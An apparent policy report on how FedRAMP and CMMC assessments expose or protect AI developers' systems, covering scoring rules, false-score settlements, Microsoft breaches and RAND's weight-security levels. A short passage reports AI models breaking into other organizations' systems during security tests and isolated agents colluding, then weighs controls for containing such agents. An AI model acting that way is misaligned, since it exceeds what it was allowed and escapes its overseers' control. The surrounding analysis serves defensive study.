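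Attackers have also broken into government systems that hold this kind of material. In January 2024, an intruder got into CISA's Chemical Security Assessment Tool through a vulnerable Ivanti remote-access device. Chemical plants had used the tool to submit their vulnerability assessments and site security plans. In June, CISA told the plants that the intruder might have accessed their submissions. It said that the data was encrypted and that it had found no evidence that anyone took it.

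The case shows that an agency whose job is to help others with security can lose control of a server that holds details of other people's security weaknesses. It doesn't show that anyone used the plans, and the tool had no connection to FedRAMP or CMMC. Still, a government repository holding the packages of many cloud companies would appeal to the same kind of attacker. Having each provider run its own portal avoids creating a single large target, but each provider must then guard its own file, and separate portals do little to protect copies that agencies download.

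There appears to be no public case of a US agency using a company's assessment file to break into that company or take its technology. This is only weak reassurance, because such an operation would probably be classified, and the company might never find out how the intruder had learned about its systems.

The government has used assessment results against companies in court under the False Claims Act. In 2025 the defense contractor MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle allegations that included reporting a misleading score. It had reported 104 out of 110 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant told it that its real score was minus 142, which is possible because unmet requirements subtract points. The company didn't correct its entry until June 2023, after it had received a subpoena. This is accountability, not an attack, but it shows that a developer can't assume its assessment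 records will stay between it and its customer.

DoD could also use what it learns when it decides whom to buy from. In purchases for national security systems, such as those for intelligence or weapons, the July 2026 rules let senior officials exclude a supplier to reduce the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert the system. Officials may consider non-public information about the company and its supply chain, including intelligence, and the rules don't bar them from considering assessment findings. They must first make a written finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and must notify Congress. If they also decide to withhold their reasons, the supplier cannot challenge the exclusion in a bid protest or in federal court. A developer in a dispute with DoD would therefore have reason to worry that assessment findings could be used to exclude it, even if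 its defences were strong.

### How much reviewers miss

Even with these rights, an agency may learn little about the risks that matter most to a developer. DoD's right to send a Medium or High Assessment team covers the systems that have to meet SP 800-171, so the team couldn't use the clause to inspect a training cluster that has never held CUI. Similarly, someone reading the invented company's FedRAMP package might see only one of the five places where the weights are stored.

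Reviewers can also struggle to understand a system that is inside the boundary. ProPublica reported in 2026 on FedRAMP's review of GCC High, the version of Microsoft's cloud for government agencies and defense contractors with sensitive data. Reviewers had spent years asking Microsoft to explain in detail how the service encrypted data as it moved between servers. By late 2024 they still lacked the documents they wanted and said they could not be confident about the system's overall security. FedRAMP approved it anyway, in large part because agencies were already using it.

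GCC High was an unusual case because the service was huge, old and complicated, and few companies have Microsoft's leverage over the government. The reviewers noticed what was missing and recorded it. But the government still didn't get a full answer, even though it had the legal authority to refuse approval and specialists asking the right questions. An agency that depends on a single AI developer for a capability it can't buy elsewhere could end up in a similar position.

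This weakens the visibility claim and does little to reduce exposure. Reviewers need explanations of how the parts of the design work together, while an attacker can do a lot with a few specific facts. A package can therefore have too little detail for a reviewer to judge whether the encryption works and still show an attacker which servers run old software.

### Fewer private assessors during the suspension

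While DoD's suspension of CMMC's next phase lasts, program managers may not require assessments by private assessors at Level 2 or by DoD's own team at Level 3, according to the National Law Review.

DoD has suspended Level 3 certification, which is a condition for winning certain contracts. Mondaq also reports that DoD still plans selected government-led assessments, which the suspension doesn't rule out. A Medium or High Assessment checks a company that already has a duty to protect CUI, and clause 7997 still gives DoD the access to conduct one.

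The result is less visibility into most contractors. Nobody outside the company examines the evidence, and DoD sees a score in which it officially has low confidence. In *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II*, Egan, Leiter and colleagues note that self-assessment has gone from an interim measure to the main means of enforcement. They expect this to increase the legal risk of an inaccurate score.

The government sees more of the few companies that DoD selects than it would have under the original plan. DoD's own staff now read the security plan and may watch the systems at work, whereas a private assessor would have sent DoD a set of results and fingerprints. If DoD chooses companies by the importance of their work, a leading AI developer is a likely candidate.

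A developer that worries more about its own government than about private assessors can still volunteer for an outside CMMC certificate. The certificate gives it an argument against a government visit, because the July 2026 rules say that Medium and High Assessments will not duplicate a CMMC assessment except in rare circumstances. But those circumstances include changes in cybersecurity threats, and such a change would be easy to find in AI.

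### Ways to limit exposure

Developers can reduce how much information leaves their premises while still showing reviewers everything they need. Each method has drawbacks, and some work much better with private assessors than with DoD.

Staff can show an assessor the full network diagram on site, in a meeting room or on a locked-down laptop, without handing over a copy. CMMC's file hashes make this practical, because DoD can use them later to confirm that the file is the one the assessor saw. A view-only portal gives agencies similar access and can log who opened each file, though it can't stop a reader from photographing the screen.

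On-site viewing gives less protection against government visitors. A standard DFARS clause forbids contractors from using their disclosure procedures to make DoD employees give up control of their own work products. A DoD assessor can therefore leave with notes, though the company can choose which documents to offer for discussion first.

A company can redact details that only an attacker needs from the list of weaknesses it shows an agency. For example, an entry might give a storage server's name, its exact software version, the missing patch and the administrator responsible. To decide whether to accept the risk, the agency needs to know that an internal storage server lacks a high-severity patch, that nobody can reach it from the internet, and when the company will fix it. It doesn't need the server's name or the administrator's. The private assessor can check the full entry and confirm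 that the shorter version is fair.

Redacting the plan works only if the developer removes identifying details and leaves the explanations. GCC High's reviewers were asking how the encryption worked, and they would be right to suspect a developer that redacted that part. A redacted plan also wouldn't satisfy a High Assessment, which is meant to compare the full plan with the real system.

**Separate systems can have separate plans.** DoD's assessment procedures provide for some contractors having several system security plans and reporting a score for each. The invented company could write a plan for its enclave that describes the connections to the rest of the network without mapping the research side. That plan still has to name any administrators the two networks share. Separate plans are most useful when the systems have separate administrators and logins.

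**A company can keep model weights off the disks that hold government information.** DoD's clearest claim after an incident is to media that contain covered defense information. If the enclave stores its model and the repair manuals on separate sets of encrypted disks, the company can hand over the disks with the manuals and offer investigators the access logs for the disks with the model. DoD still has the right to ask for more when a forensic analysis requires it, but somebody has to explain why the analysis requires the weights. The separation will be imperfect, because a running model has to read the manuals and the clause counts memory chips as media if they record covered defense information.

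A developer should agree on the procedure for an investigation before anything goes wrong. It can mark its architecture documents and model files as proprietary, name the staff who will deal with DoD's investigators, and propose that any examination of machines holding weights take place on its own premises. Clause 7012 provides for DoD "access" for forensic analysis, which allows that arrangement, although DoD doesn't have to accept it. A developer that sells through a defense contractor should settle the same points with that contractor, because the clause doesn't list its limits on disclosure among the terms that the contractor must pass on to a cloud provider.

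## Judging what a passing result shows

DoD knows little about a contractor's defences beyond the contractor's score against the 110 requirements of SP 800-171. FedRAMP doesn't publish a comparable score, but customers may likewise treat its approval as a sign that a service is secure. Either result can mislead, because the company may lack controls it claims to have, or it may have them all and a capable attacker could still break in.

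### How the Level 2 score works

A company starts with 110 points and loses 1, 3 or 5 for each requirement it doesn't meet. The deduction depends on what could happen without the control, according to *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, DoD's rule in the online federal regulations (eCFR).

| Points lost | Expected effect if the control is missing | Requirements | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Significant exploitation of the network, or theft of CUI | 42 | Scanning for vulnerabilities, blocking malicious software |
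| 3 | A specific and confined effect on security | 14 | Screening staff, giving users only the access they need |
| 1 | A limited or indirect effect | 51 | Dividing sensitive duties between people, showing security notices at login |

The other three requirements have their own rules. A company loses 5 points if nobody uses multi-factor login, but 3 if only remote and privileged users have it. It loses 5 points if it doesn't encrypt CUI, and 3 if it encrypts CUI with a product that hasn't passed the government's validation. The system security plan has no point value, because an assessor can't complete the assessment without one. A company that had a plan but failed every other requirement would score minus 203.

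A company can win contracts with a conditional status before it scores the full 110 points. The rules in eCFR require at least 88 points (80%) and a plan for closing the remaining gaps. Only 1-point gaps may stay open, except for the 3-point gap for unvalidated encryption. A few 1-point requirements, such as escorting visitors and keeping logs of physical access, must be met from the start. The company has 180 days to close the gaps before the status expires.

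Suppose the invented AI developer assesses its enclave and finds 13 unmet requirements: three worth 5 points, four worth 3 and six worth 1. None involves encryption or is one of the 1-point requirements that must be in place from the start. Its score is 110 − 15 − 12 − 6 = 77, so it fails, even though it meets 97 of the 110 requirements. The table shows what happens as it fixes the gaps.

| Gaps fixed so far | Score | Status |
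|---|---|---|
| None | 77 | None |
| The three 5-point gaps | 92 | None, because the 3-point gaps are still open |
| The 5-point and 3-point gaps | 104 | Conditional, for up to 180 days |
| All 13 | 110 | Final |

Companies with the same score can therefore get different results. A company that scores 105 because of five 1-point gaps may get conditional status, but one that scores 105 because of a single 5-point gap can't.

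A perfect score of 110 can also include known weaknesses. Assessors count a requirement as met if the company has documented a lasting exception, such as a test machine that nobody can fully secure. They also count it as met if the company has a temporary deficiency but is reviewing it and making progress on a fix. These allowances are sensible, since every large network always has something broken. But a customer who sees the score in DoD's database can't tell whether the company relied on them.

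### What the points leave out

The score measures which controls a company is missing, not which attackers it could stop. DoD set the same point values for every contractor, whether the contractor's main worry is ransomware or a foreign intelligence service that has recruited an employee.

This matters for theft by insiders. SP 800-171 requires companies to divide duties so that one person can't do serious harm without an accomplice. This is the closest requirement in the list to making two people approve each copy of the weights, but it is worth only 1 point, the same as displaying a security notice at login. Training staff to recognize signs of an insider threat is also worth 1 point. A company could fail both requirements and still get conditional status with a score of 108, without two of its main defences against a bribed engineer.

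Adding up the points also treats each gap as a separate problem, but attackers can combine gaps. A forgotten account or a lack of log reviews may be harmless on its own, but an intruder who discovers both can use the account for months without anyone noticing.

Even a score of 110 for the hypothetical developer's enclave would give a customer no information about the master copy of the weights, because that copy is outside the boundary.

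### Whether contractors have the controls they report

Before CMMC, the Department of Defense relied on bidders' own statements that they met SP 800-171. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) tested some of those statements. The secretary of defense had asked for the audit after contractors reported 248 cyber incidents between March 2015 and June 2018, according to *DoD OIG Releases Report on Audit of Contractor CUI Controls* (2019), an article from the defense industry association NDIA.

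The auditors selected 26 companies with contracts worth at least $1 million, but could evaluate the contracts of only nine. Across those nine, they found weak passwords, unfixed vulnerabilities, and problems with multi-factor login, CUI on removable media and the tracking of security incidents. Inside Defense reported that the military services and defense agencies had no process for checking whether companies used the required controls.

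Nine companies are too few to estimate how many contractors fall short. But the audit shows that a promise in a contract was not enough to get basic controls into place, and that DoD's buyers had no way to tell when controls were missing.

The error can be large. MORSECORP, a contractor, reported a score of 104, but a consultant put it at minus 142. The consultant found that the company had not implemented 78% of the requirements, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2025). The company also admitted that for three years it had lacked a consolidated security plan for each of its systems, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. Under today's rule, an assessor can't complete an assessment without such a plan.

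The government learned of the case through a whistleblower, who received $851,000 of the settlement. DoD had held the false score in its database for more than two years without finding the error.

A similar case followed in November 2026, when the aerospace contractors ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace agreed to pay $13 million. According to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), the government alleged that they had submitted inaccurate assessments, lacked required security plans and stored defense information with a cloud provider without ensuring that the provider met the FedRAMP Moderate standard.

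The two cases can't show how common false scores are, because prosecutors pursue the companies they hear about. They also don't show that a low score leads to a breach. Foley & Lardner point out that the MORSECORP settlement doesn't mention any compromise of CUI, and the government identified no breach at ILC. Intruders may never have tried, or may have succeeded without anyone noticing. A company that lacks most of the required controls probably also lacks the logs it would need to detect an intrusion.

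### Whether outside assessors are more reliable

An outside assessor should catch a company that claims a score of 104 when it deserves minus 142. Assessors' reliability in closer cases is harder to determine because CMMC's certification requirement never took full effect.

The best evidence comes from the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD’s Process for Authorizing Third‑Party Organizations* (2025). The auditors examined 11 of the 48 assessment firms that the Cyber AB had authorized by September 2023. All 11 had met ten of the twelve conditions for authorization, but there were problems with the other two:

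- The Cyber AB had no signed agreement and code of conduct on file for two of the firms. Its chief executive said the documents might have gone missing during a change of computer systems.
- The Cyber AB had authorized four firms without verifying that their quality control leads held the required certification.
- For staff that firms claimed to employ, the Cyber AB had checked only whether they had a company email address. A person who had left the firm could still have one.

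These are failures of paperwork and supervision, and they don't prove that any of the firms assessed a contractor badly. DoD has since replaced the requirement for a certified quality control lead with a broader requirement for a quality assurance function.

The auditors also watched DoD's own team assess three firms that wanted to become assessors. They agreed with the team on 328 of 330 requirements. But a candidate had to meet every requirement to pass, and the auditors thought two of the three should have failed.

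Both disagreements were about disabling inactive accounts. One firm had not set a period after which it would disable them, and the other had a rule for individual accounts but not for shared ones. DoD's assessors replied that both firms met the intent of the requirement, since the first had only two employees and the team considered shared accounts a prohibited practice. A contractor with the same gap would lose 1 point and could still get conditional status. So trained people can agree almost completely about the same evidence and still disagree about who passed, at least when a company is close to the passing threshold.

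#### Who pays the assessor

Because contractors choose and pay their own assessors, an assessor known to be strict may lose clients to a more lenient one. The code of conduct requires firms to avoid conflicts of interest, and the Cyber AB can withdraw a firm's authorization for breaking it. However, the inspector general noted that the Cyber AB can't enforce the code without a signed copy.

An experiment in pollution auditing suggests that the incentive matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) studied factories in Gujarat, India, which normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that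 a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of who pays. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than the quality of a company's security.

CMMC's shortage of assessors probably weakened their incentive to be lenient for a while, since a firm with a full waiting list can be strict without running out of clients. Now that certification is voluntary for most contractors, assessors may have to compete harder for the clients who remain. GAO, Congress's audit agency, found that DoD had no plan for a shortage of assessors. Authorizing many new firms would end a shortage quickly, but those firms would need the careful vetting that the inspector general found lacking.

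### Approved services with serious weaknesses

Two cases involving Microsoft show what can go wrong even after approval. Both matter to AI developers because large cloud companies host their models for government customers.

#### The 2023 email theft

In May and June 2023, attackers linked to the Chinese government read email in a Microsoft cloud service that had FedRAMP approval. The email belonged to 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The attackers took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts, published its review of the theft in 2024.

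The attackers had a signing key, a secret number that Microsoft's servers used to prove that a login was genuine. With it they could forge logins without knowing anyone's password. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts, but a flaw in the software that checked logins let it work for government email too. The old key was still valid because Microsoft had stopped replacing its consumer keys in 2021, after a replacement caused an outage. When the board reported, Microsoft still didn't know how the attackers had got the key.

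The board concluded that the theft was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It recommended that FedRAMP set up special reviews of approved services after serious incidents, and that NIST give more weight to attacks on cloud providers when it updates its controls.

NIST's catalogue already had controls for managing keys, but Microsoft failed to apply good practice to a system that served consumers. The failure exposed government customers because that system was connected to theirs in a way Microsoft had overlooked. An assessor who focused on the government's email might never have checked the age of a consumer key. An AI developer that serves agencies and the public from related systems could make the same mistake.

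This case can't show whether FedRAMP makes cloud services safer on average, because nobody can count the attacks its controls prevented. The State Department discovered the theft through extra logs it had paid for and an alert it had written itself, and government control sets are meant to encourage that kind of logging.

#### Foreign engineers on DoD systems

In July 2025, ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain DoD cloud systems, including some that held data at IL4 and IL5. DoD restricts who can access such systems, so Microsoft hired "digital escorts" in the United States. An engineer in China described the work or supplied the commands, and an escort with the right clearance entered the commands.

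Many escorts didn't have the technical skill to tell whether a command was harmful. Only cleared people touched the system, but an engineer whom a foreign government could pressure decided what they typed. The arrangement followed the access rule but did little against the disloyal staff the rule was meant to stop.

Microsoft said it had told the government about the escorts during the authorization process. ProPublica later obtained a security plan Microsoft had submitted to DoD, which described escorted access but did not mention that any of the engineers were in China, so a reviewer could have read the plan carefully and still missed the main risk. Within days of the first report, Microsoft said it would stop using engineers in China for this work, and DoD later ordered an investigation. There is no public evidence that any engineers used the access to spy or cause damage.

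### Flaws in the standards

A company can also have security problems because it did exactly what a standard required. *Compliance Cautions* (Stevens et al., 2020) looks for such problems in three American standards, for federal tax information, payment cards and the electric grid. It treats each standard as a literal checklist and asks what could still go wrong at an organization that complied perfectly.

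The researchers found 148 issues of varying severity. Experts at organizations that used the standards assessed 49 of them. They confirmed that 36 existed in their own organizations, thought another 10 could plausibly occur elsewhere, and rejected the other three. The researchers also found no clear way to report a flaw in a standard to the body that maintains it, so the same flaw could persist at every organization that complied.

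The study is relevant here because the tax standard, like FedRAMP, draws on NIST's SP 800-53. But it did not examine FedRAMP or CMMC, and the researchers chose to read the standards literally. A company with a good security team would notice some of the flaws and do more than the text required. The study also did not measure whether organizations with these issues had more breaches.

### Controls, certificates and breach rates

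There appears to be no public study comparing breaches at CMMC-certified companies with breaches at similar uncertified ones. The closest evidence comes from insurance.

The British government says organizations with the controls in Cyber Essentials, its basic security scheme, make 92% fewer insurance claims than those without them. In 2023, the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared companies' answers to security questionnaires with their later claims. Companies that hardened their systems, for example by turning off features they didn't need, were almost six times less likely to have an incident than those that didn't.

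These differences are large, and the controls probably explain at least some of them. But neither comparison can separate the effect of the controls from other traits of the companies that adopt them. A company that adopts Cyber Essentials may also have better managers, newer computers and more money for security staff. Marsh McLennan's data has the same problem, and companies may have answered its questionnaires inaccurately.

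Insurance claims also come mostly from ordinary crime, such as ransomware and fraud, which victims notice because the attacker demands money or takes it. A foreign intelligence service that copied an AI developer's weights would try to go unnoticed, so the developer might never make a claim. A set of controls could therefore greatly reduce claims but do little to prevent that theft.

DoD could do better with the contractors' scores, incident reports and results of its own assessments that it already holds. It could compare companies of similar size and type of work, using only scores that government teams had checked. Even then, a better-defended company could appear to have more breaches, because its good logs help it find intrusions that a careless company misses. DoD could partly correct for this by having its own teams search for intruders at a random sample of both kinds of company.

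### The dispute over CMMC

DoD's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, defended the suspension at a conference on September 9, 2026. "Compliance doesn't equal security," she said (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). She repeated her objection to checks at a single point in time and said security should be continuous and keep pace with the threat. She also complained that CMMC was all about data and did not consider how to keep a factory's production line running during an attack.

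Her second complaint applies to AI developers too. CMMC was not designed to protect production lines or model weights. Both belong to the contractor, but losing either could hurt DoD even if no government document leaked.

Cost is the other main argument for the suspension, although government estimates cited by DoD suggest that most of the cost would remain without an outside assessor. EDUCAUSE, an association for technology staff at universities, argues that managing and documenting compliance often costs more than the security measures. *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* (Cummings, 2026) suggests that universities could spend the savings from simpler paperwork on reducing actual risks. Universities have a reason to emphasize these costs because they bear them, but the claim about compliance costs is plausible for a small organization that must write the same policies as a large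 one.

Defenders of outside assessment reply that unchecked self-reports were worse. The assessment firms asked Davies how anyone would now prove that contractors were following federal policy, and she acknowledged that DoD still had to resolve that question. The firms would profit from a return to mandatory certification, but the 2019 audit and the MORSECORP case support the defenders' argument.

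Redspin's summer survey is weaker support. MeriTalk reports that 75% of respondents saw value in Level 2 certification beyond contract eligibility, and that 58.3% of that group, or about 44% of all respondents, cited better security. Redspin sells assessments, and some respondents had already paid for certification, which gave them a reason to think it worthwhile.

Some contractors take a position between the two. Lyndon Lattie, whose five-person company had received the quote of just under $200,000, told Congress at the November hearing that "the answer is not to lower the bar", according to MeriTalk. He wanted DoD to apply the requirements to the information that matters and help small companies meet them.

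Davies is right that a company can comply and still be insecure, as the Microsoft cases show, but that is a poor reason to rely on self-assessment. Wakeman (2026) reported in *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review* that DoD kept self-assessment when it dropped mandatory outside certification. A Level 2 self-assessment also describes a single point in time, and contractors need to repeat it only every three years. Removing the outside assessor saves money, but it leaves DoD with the same limited measure of security and less reason to believe the result.

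Continuous monitoring would improve on both, since it could reveal within hours that a company had switched off a control. Somebody would still have to choose the right systems to monitor. An automatic check on the age of signing keys could have caught Microsoft's old key, but only if it had covered the consumer accounts system.

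## Checking the controls against an independent list of attackers

A developer can find the gaps in a control set by comparing it with a list of attackers that somebody else drew up for another purpose. The comparison has three steps:

1. List the attackers, what each one wants and what each one can do. Do this before opening the control set, because a list written afterwards tends to contain only the attackers that the controls already stop.
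2. Mark each attacker as covered, partly covered or absent, and record which controls justify the mark.
3. Decide what to add for each gap, and write down any gap that the company chooses to accept.

Suppose the list includes an engineer who takes a bribe to copy the weights. FedRAMP Moderate requires the developer to screen its staff and give each person only the access they need. This engineer passed the screening and works with the weights every day, so the controls cover the attack only partly. The developer could require two people to approve each copy, or let the engineer run experiments through an interface that returns results but not the weights. If it does neither, it has accepted that one bribed engineer can take the model, and someone senior should sign off on that decision.

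### RAND's attackers and security levels

The best-known public list for this purpose is in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the nonprofit research organization RAND. RAND interviewed 32 experts for the report, including 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. The report sorts attackers into five categories of "operational capacity" (OC), based on the resources behind an operation. It also defines five security levels (SL), each describing the protection a system needs against the OC category with the same number.

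| Category | Rough scale of one operation | Typical attackers | Level needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists | SL1 |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million, or someone already inside | Criminal groups, disgruntled employees, terrorists | SL3 |
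| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, help from a state | Many foreign intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | SL4 |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, infrastructure a state has built over decades | The most capable states | SL5 |

RAND built the levels from 38 ways to steal weights, ranging from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the site. Experts scored how feasible each method was for each category of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND generally put the defence against a method in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1. For example, if only OC4 and OC5 could feasibly read signals leaking from a company's equipment, shielding against this would first appear in SL4. Eight of the 38 methods were probably infeasible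 for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for a more capable attacker. RAND then revised the levels over several rounds with the experts, so the levels also reflect judgement.

The scores describe a single operation against an average technology company. A valuable target will face many operations. If each had a hypothetical 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts would succeed is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). RAND also warns that the scores may be too low for states. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public.

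An AI developer has to fill three gaps in the list. It covers only the theft, copying or imitation of weights, so it leaves out poisoned training data and tampering. None of the 38 methods involves the developer's own AI agents, which are models that use software on their own to carry out tasks. And most of RAND's analysis of state attackers assumes a foreign state.

RAND revised the report in June 2024, but only to correct formatting, add acknowledgments and expand an appendix. RAND's later report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, applies the five attacker categories to the techniques used to build models. It lists 44 attack methods and proposes five matching levels. These techniques are harder to guard than weights because an employee can give one away in a short conversation. RAND calls the new framework descriptive, so a developer still must decide which attackers to stop.

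### How four control sets compare

The table below applies when the weights and the systems that train them are inside the assessment boundary. For copies of the weights outside it, every cell would be "absent".

The FedRAMP columns use the Rev5 baselines, because 20x providers show their security through indicators. The CMMC columns use the older SP 800-171 and the requirements that DoD selected from the 2021 edition of SP 800-172. The selected SP 800-172 requirements have numbers ending in "e". High includes the controls listed for Moderate, and Level 3 includes those listed for Level 2.

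"Covered" means the controls address the attacker's usual methods. "Partly" means they address some methods but leave open at least one that could succeed by itself. "Absent" means no control addresses the attack. These marks are judgements, which readers can check or dispute using the codes.

| Attacker | FedRAMP Moderate | FedRAMP High | CMMC Level 2 | CMMC Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals | Covered: IA-2(1), IA-2(2), RA-5, SI-2, SI-3 | Covered: same controls | Covered: 3.5.3, 3.11.2, 3.14.1, 3.14.2 | Covered: adds 3.12.1e |
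| Foreign intelligence services stealing weights | Partly: SC-7, SI-4, AU-6 | Partly: adds SC-7(10) | Partly: 3.13.1, 3.14.6, 3.3.5 | Partly: adds 3.6.1e, 3.11.2e, 3.13.4e |
| Bribed or coerced staff | Partly: AC-5, AC-6, PS-3 | Partly: adds IR-4(6) | Partly: 3.1.4, 3.1.5, 3.9.1 | Partly: adds 3.9.2e |
| Tampering with training data or weights | Partly: CM-3, SI-7 | Partly: adds SI-7(15) | Partly: 3.4.3, 3.4.5 | Partly: adds 3.4.1e, 3.14.1e |
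| The developer's own AI agents acting without authorization | Partly: AC-6, SC-7(5) | Partly: adds SC-7(10) | Partly: 3.1.1, 3.1.5, 3.13.6 | Partly: adds 3.13.4e |
| Home state: covert intrusion | Partly: as for foreign services | Partly: as for foreign services | Partly: as for foreign services | Partly: as for foreign services |
| Home state: legal compulsion | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
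| Home state: misuse of granted access | Partly: PE-3, AU-2 | Partly: same controls | Partly: 3.10.3, 3.3.1 | Partly: same controls |

All four sets do well against ordinary crime. They require multi-factor login (IA-2, 3.5.3), vulnerability scans (RA-5, 3.11.2), fixes for known flaws (SI-2, 3.14.1) and malware protection (SI-3, 3.14.2). Most criminals look for a company that has neglected one of these. The mark is more generous for the richest groups in OC3, which might spend part of a million-dollar budget on a software flaw unknown to the vendor.

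#### Foreign intelligence services

The four sets require a developer to guard the edge of its network (SC-7, 3.13.1), watch for intrusions (SI-4, 3.14.6) and review its logs (AU-6, 3.3.5). FedRAMP High also requires the provider to prevent people from moving information out of the system without permission, and to test whether they can (SC-7(10)). That control suits weights well, since a thief has to move a very large file to steal them.

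Of the four sets of controls, CMMC Level 3 is the best at finding an intruder who is already inside, because it requires a security operations center (3.6.1e) and threat hunting (3.11.2e). It also requires isolation (3.13.4e). RAND's list of attack methods includes picking up signals that leak from equipment, but none of the four sets requires shielding against this.

RAND cites a US intelligence assessment that several foreign agencies can penetrate and disrupt various kinds of American critical infrastructure. It concludes that the requirements and resources in those sectors aren't enough to keep foreign states out consistently. This evidence is indirect and only suggestive for cloud services, because power plants and pipelines follow different rules.

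#### Bribed or coerced staff

The controls against insiders divide sensitive duties between people (AC-5, 3.1.4), limit each person's access (AC-6, 3.1.5) and screen staff (PS-3, 3.9.1). FedRAMP High adds a plan for handling incidents that involve insiders (IR-4(6)), and CMMC Level 3 adds steps to take when damaging information emerges about an employee (3.9.2e).

The main omission is two-person approval, which NIST calls dual authorization. Neither CMMC Level 3 nor the FedRAMP baselines include it. NIST has already written requirements that could close this gap: AC-3(2) in SP 800-53 and 3.1.1e in the 2021 edition of SP 800-172.

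The omission matters because RAND's experts disagreed about many methods of attack but generally agreed that insiders were a major risk. RAND lists bribery, extortion and the placement of job candidates. Screening would probably miss an employee whom a foreign service starts threatening two years after they are hired.

#### Tampering

FedRAMP requires providers to control changes (CM-3) and detect unauthorized changes to software and information (SI-7). At the High baseline, they must also check that software carries a valid digital signature before installing it (SI-7(15)). CMMC Level 2 requires only change control (3.4.3, 3.4.5), because SP 800-171 focuses on keeping information confidential. Level 3 adds a trusted store of approved components (3.4.1e) and integrity checks on essential software (3.14.1e).

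These controls need a good copy to compare with, so they offer little protection against poisoned training data. None of the four sets requires the developer to screen training data for harmful examples.

#### The developer's own AI agents

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that their models had broken into other organizations' systems during security tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the OpenAI case and found that agents meant to be isolated from each other had exchanged messages and cooperated in the attack.

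The control sets apply to agents. NIST's rules on limiting access cover "processes acting on behalf of users" as well as users (AC-6, 3.1.1). Networks must also block any connection that nobody has specifically allowed (SC-7(5), 3.13.6). If a developer applied these rules strictly to its test systems, it would be much harder for an agent to break into other systems from there.

But the rules were written for processes that do roughly what their users started them to do. They don't specify when an agent needs a person's approval, how to keep a thousand agents from working together, or who should watch an agent that has valid credentials and is trying to get around a restriction. Developers have to decide these things themselves, and an assessor could pass them whatever they decide.

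### Three ways a home state could get the weights

An American agency could secretly break into a developer's network. The defences that slow down a foreign intelligence service would slow down a domestic one too, so the four sets partly cover this attack even though none of them mentions it. But a domestic agency's officers can operate near the company's buildings more easily than foreign spies can, and other parts of the government may already hold the company's security plan. RAND warns that weights will be "significantly harder" to secure if local intelligence services have a history of operating domestically.

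A government could also legally order the company to hand over its weights. The company's own administrators would then make the copy, with every required approval. No technical control can prevent this, because a company that can run and update a model can also copy it when a court orders it to. If the encryption keys are split between several employees, the order only has to cover all of them.

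Technical controls can still affect how such a demand arrives. If no employee can copy the weights alone, an official can't get them by pressuring one engineer. The demand has to go to managers and lawyers, who can ask for its legal basis, challenge it in court or negotiate to narrow it. RAND's list also includes "organizational leverage attacks", which put pressure on the company as a whole. A developer facing that kind of pressure depends mostly on judges, legislators and its own willingness to fight.

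Officials could also misuse access the company granted for a good reason, such as an inspection or an investigation after a cyber incident. Technical controls can limit what that access includes. FedRAMP and CMMC require companies to escort visitors (PE-3, 3.10.3) and keep logs (AU-2, 3.3.1), and neither requirement exempts government inspectors. A developer could also give inspectors accounts that expire after a day and can't open the weights, but only legal limits apply once officials leave with a document or a disk.

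### Efforts to extend the control sets

Three efforts would add requirements written for AI. NIST is preparing additions to its catalogue, the nonprofit SL5 Task Force has drafted a standard for RAND's highest security level, and section 1513 of the fiscal year 2026 defense policy act requires DoD to write a security framework. The table shows which gaps each could fill.

| Attacker | NIST's overlays | SL5 draft | Section 1513 |
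|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign intelligence services stealing weights | Possibly | Yes | Yes |
| Bribed or coerced staff | Unclear | Yes | DoD's own workforce; contractors' staff unclear |
| Tampering with training data or weights | Yes, if NIST finishes them | Partly | Yes |
| The developer's own AI agents | Possibly | Partly | Not mentioned |
| Home state: covert intrusion | No | Yes, without naming it | Not mentioned |
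| Home state: legal compulsion | No | No | No |
| Home state: misuse of granted access | No | Partly, through escorts | No |

#### NIST's control overlays

An overlay adapts the SP 800-53 catalogue to a particular technology by filling in blanks, adding guidance or selecting extra controls. NIST plans overlays for five uses of AI: assistants built on language models, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development. The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists training data and model weights among the components the overlays will address.

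The work is behind schedule. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and aimed to release the first public draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began that October. In January 2026 it released an annotated outline instead and invited comments until February 13. On December 2, 2026, the outline was still the newest document on the project page.

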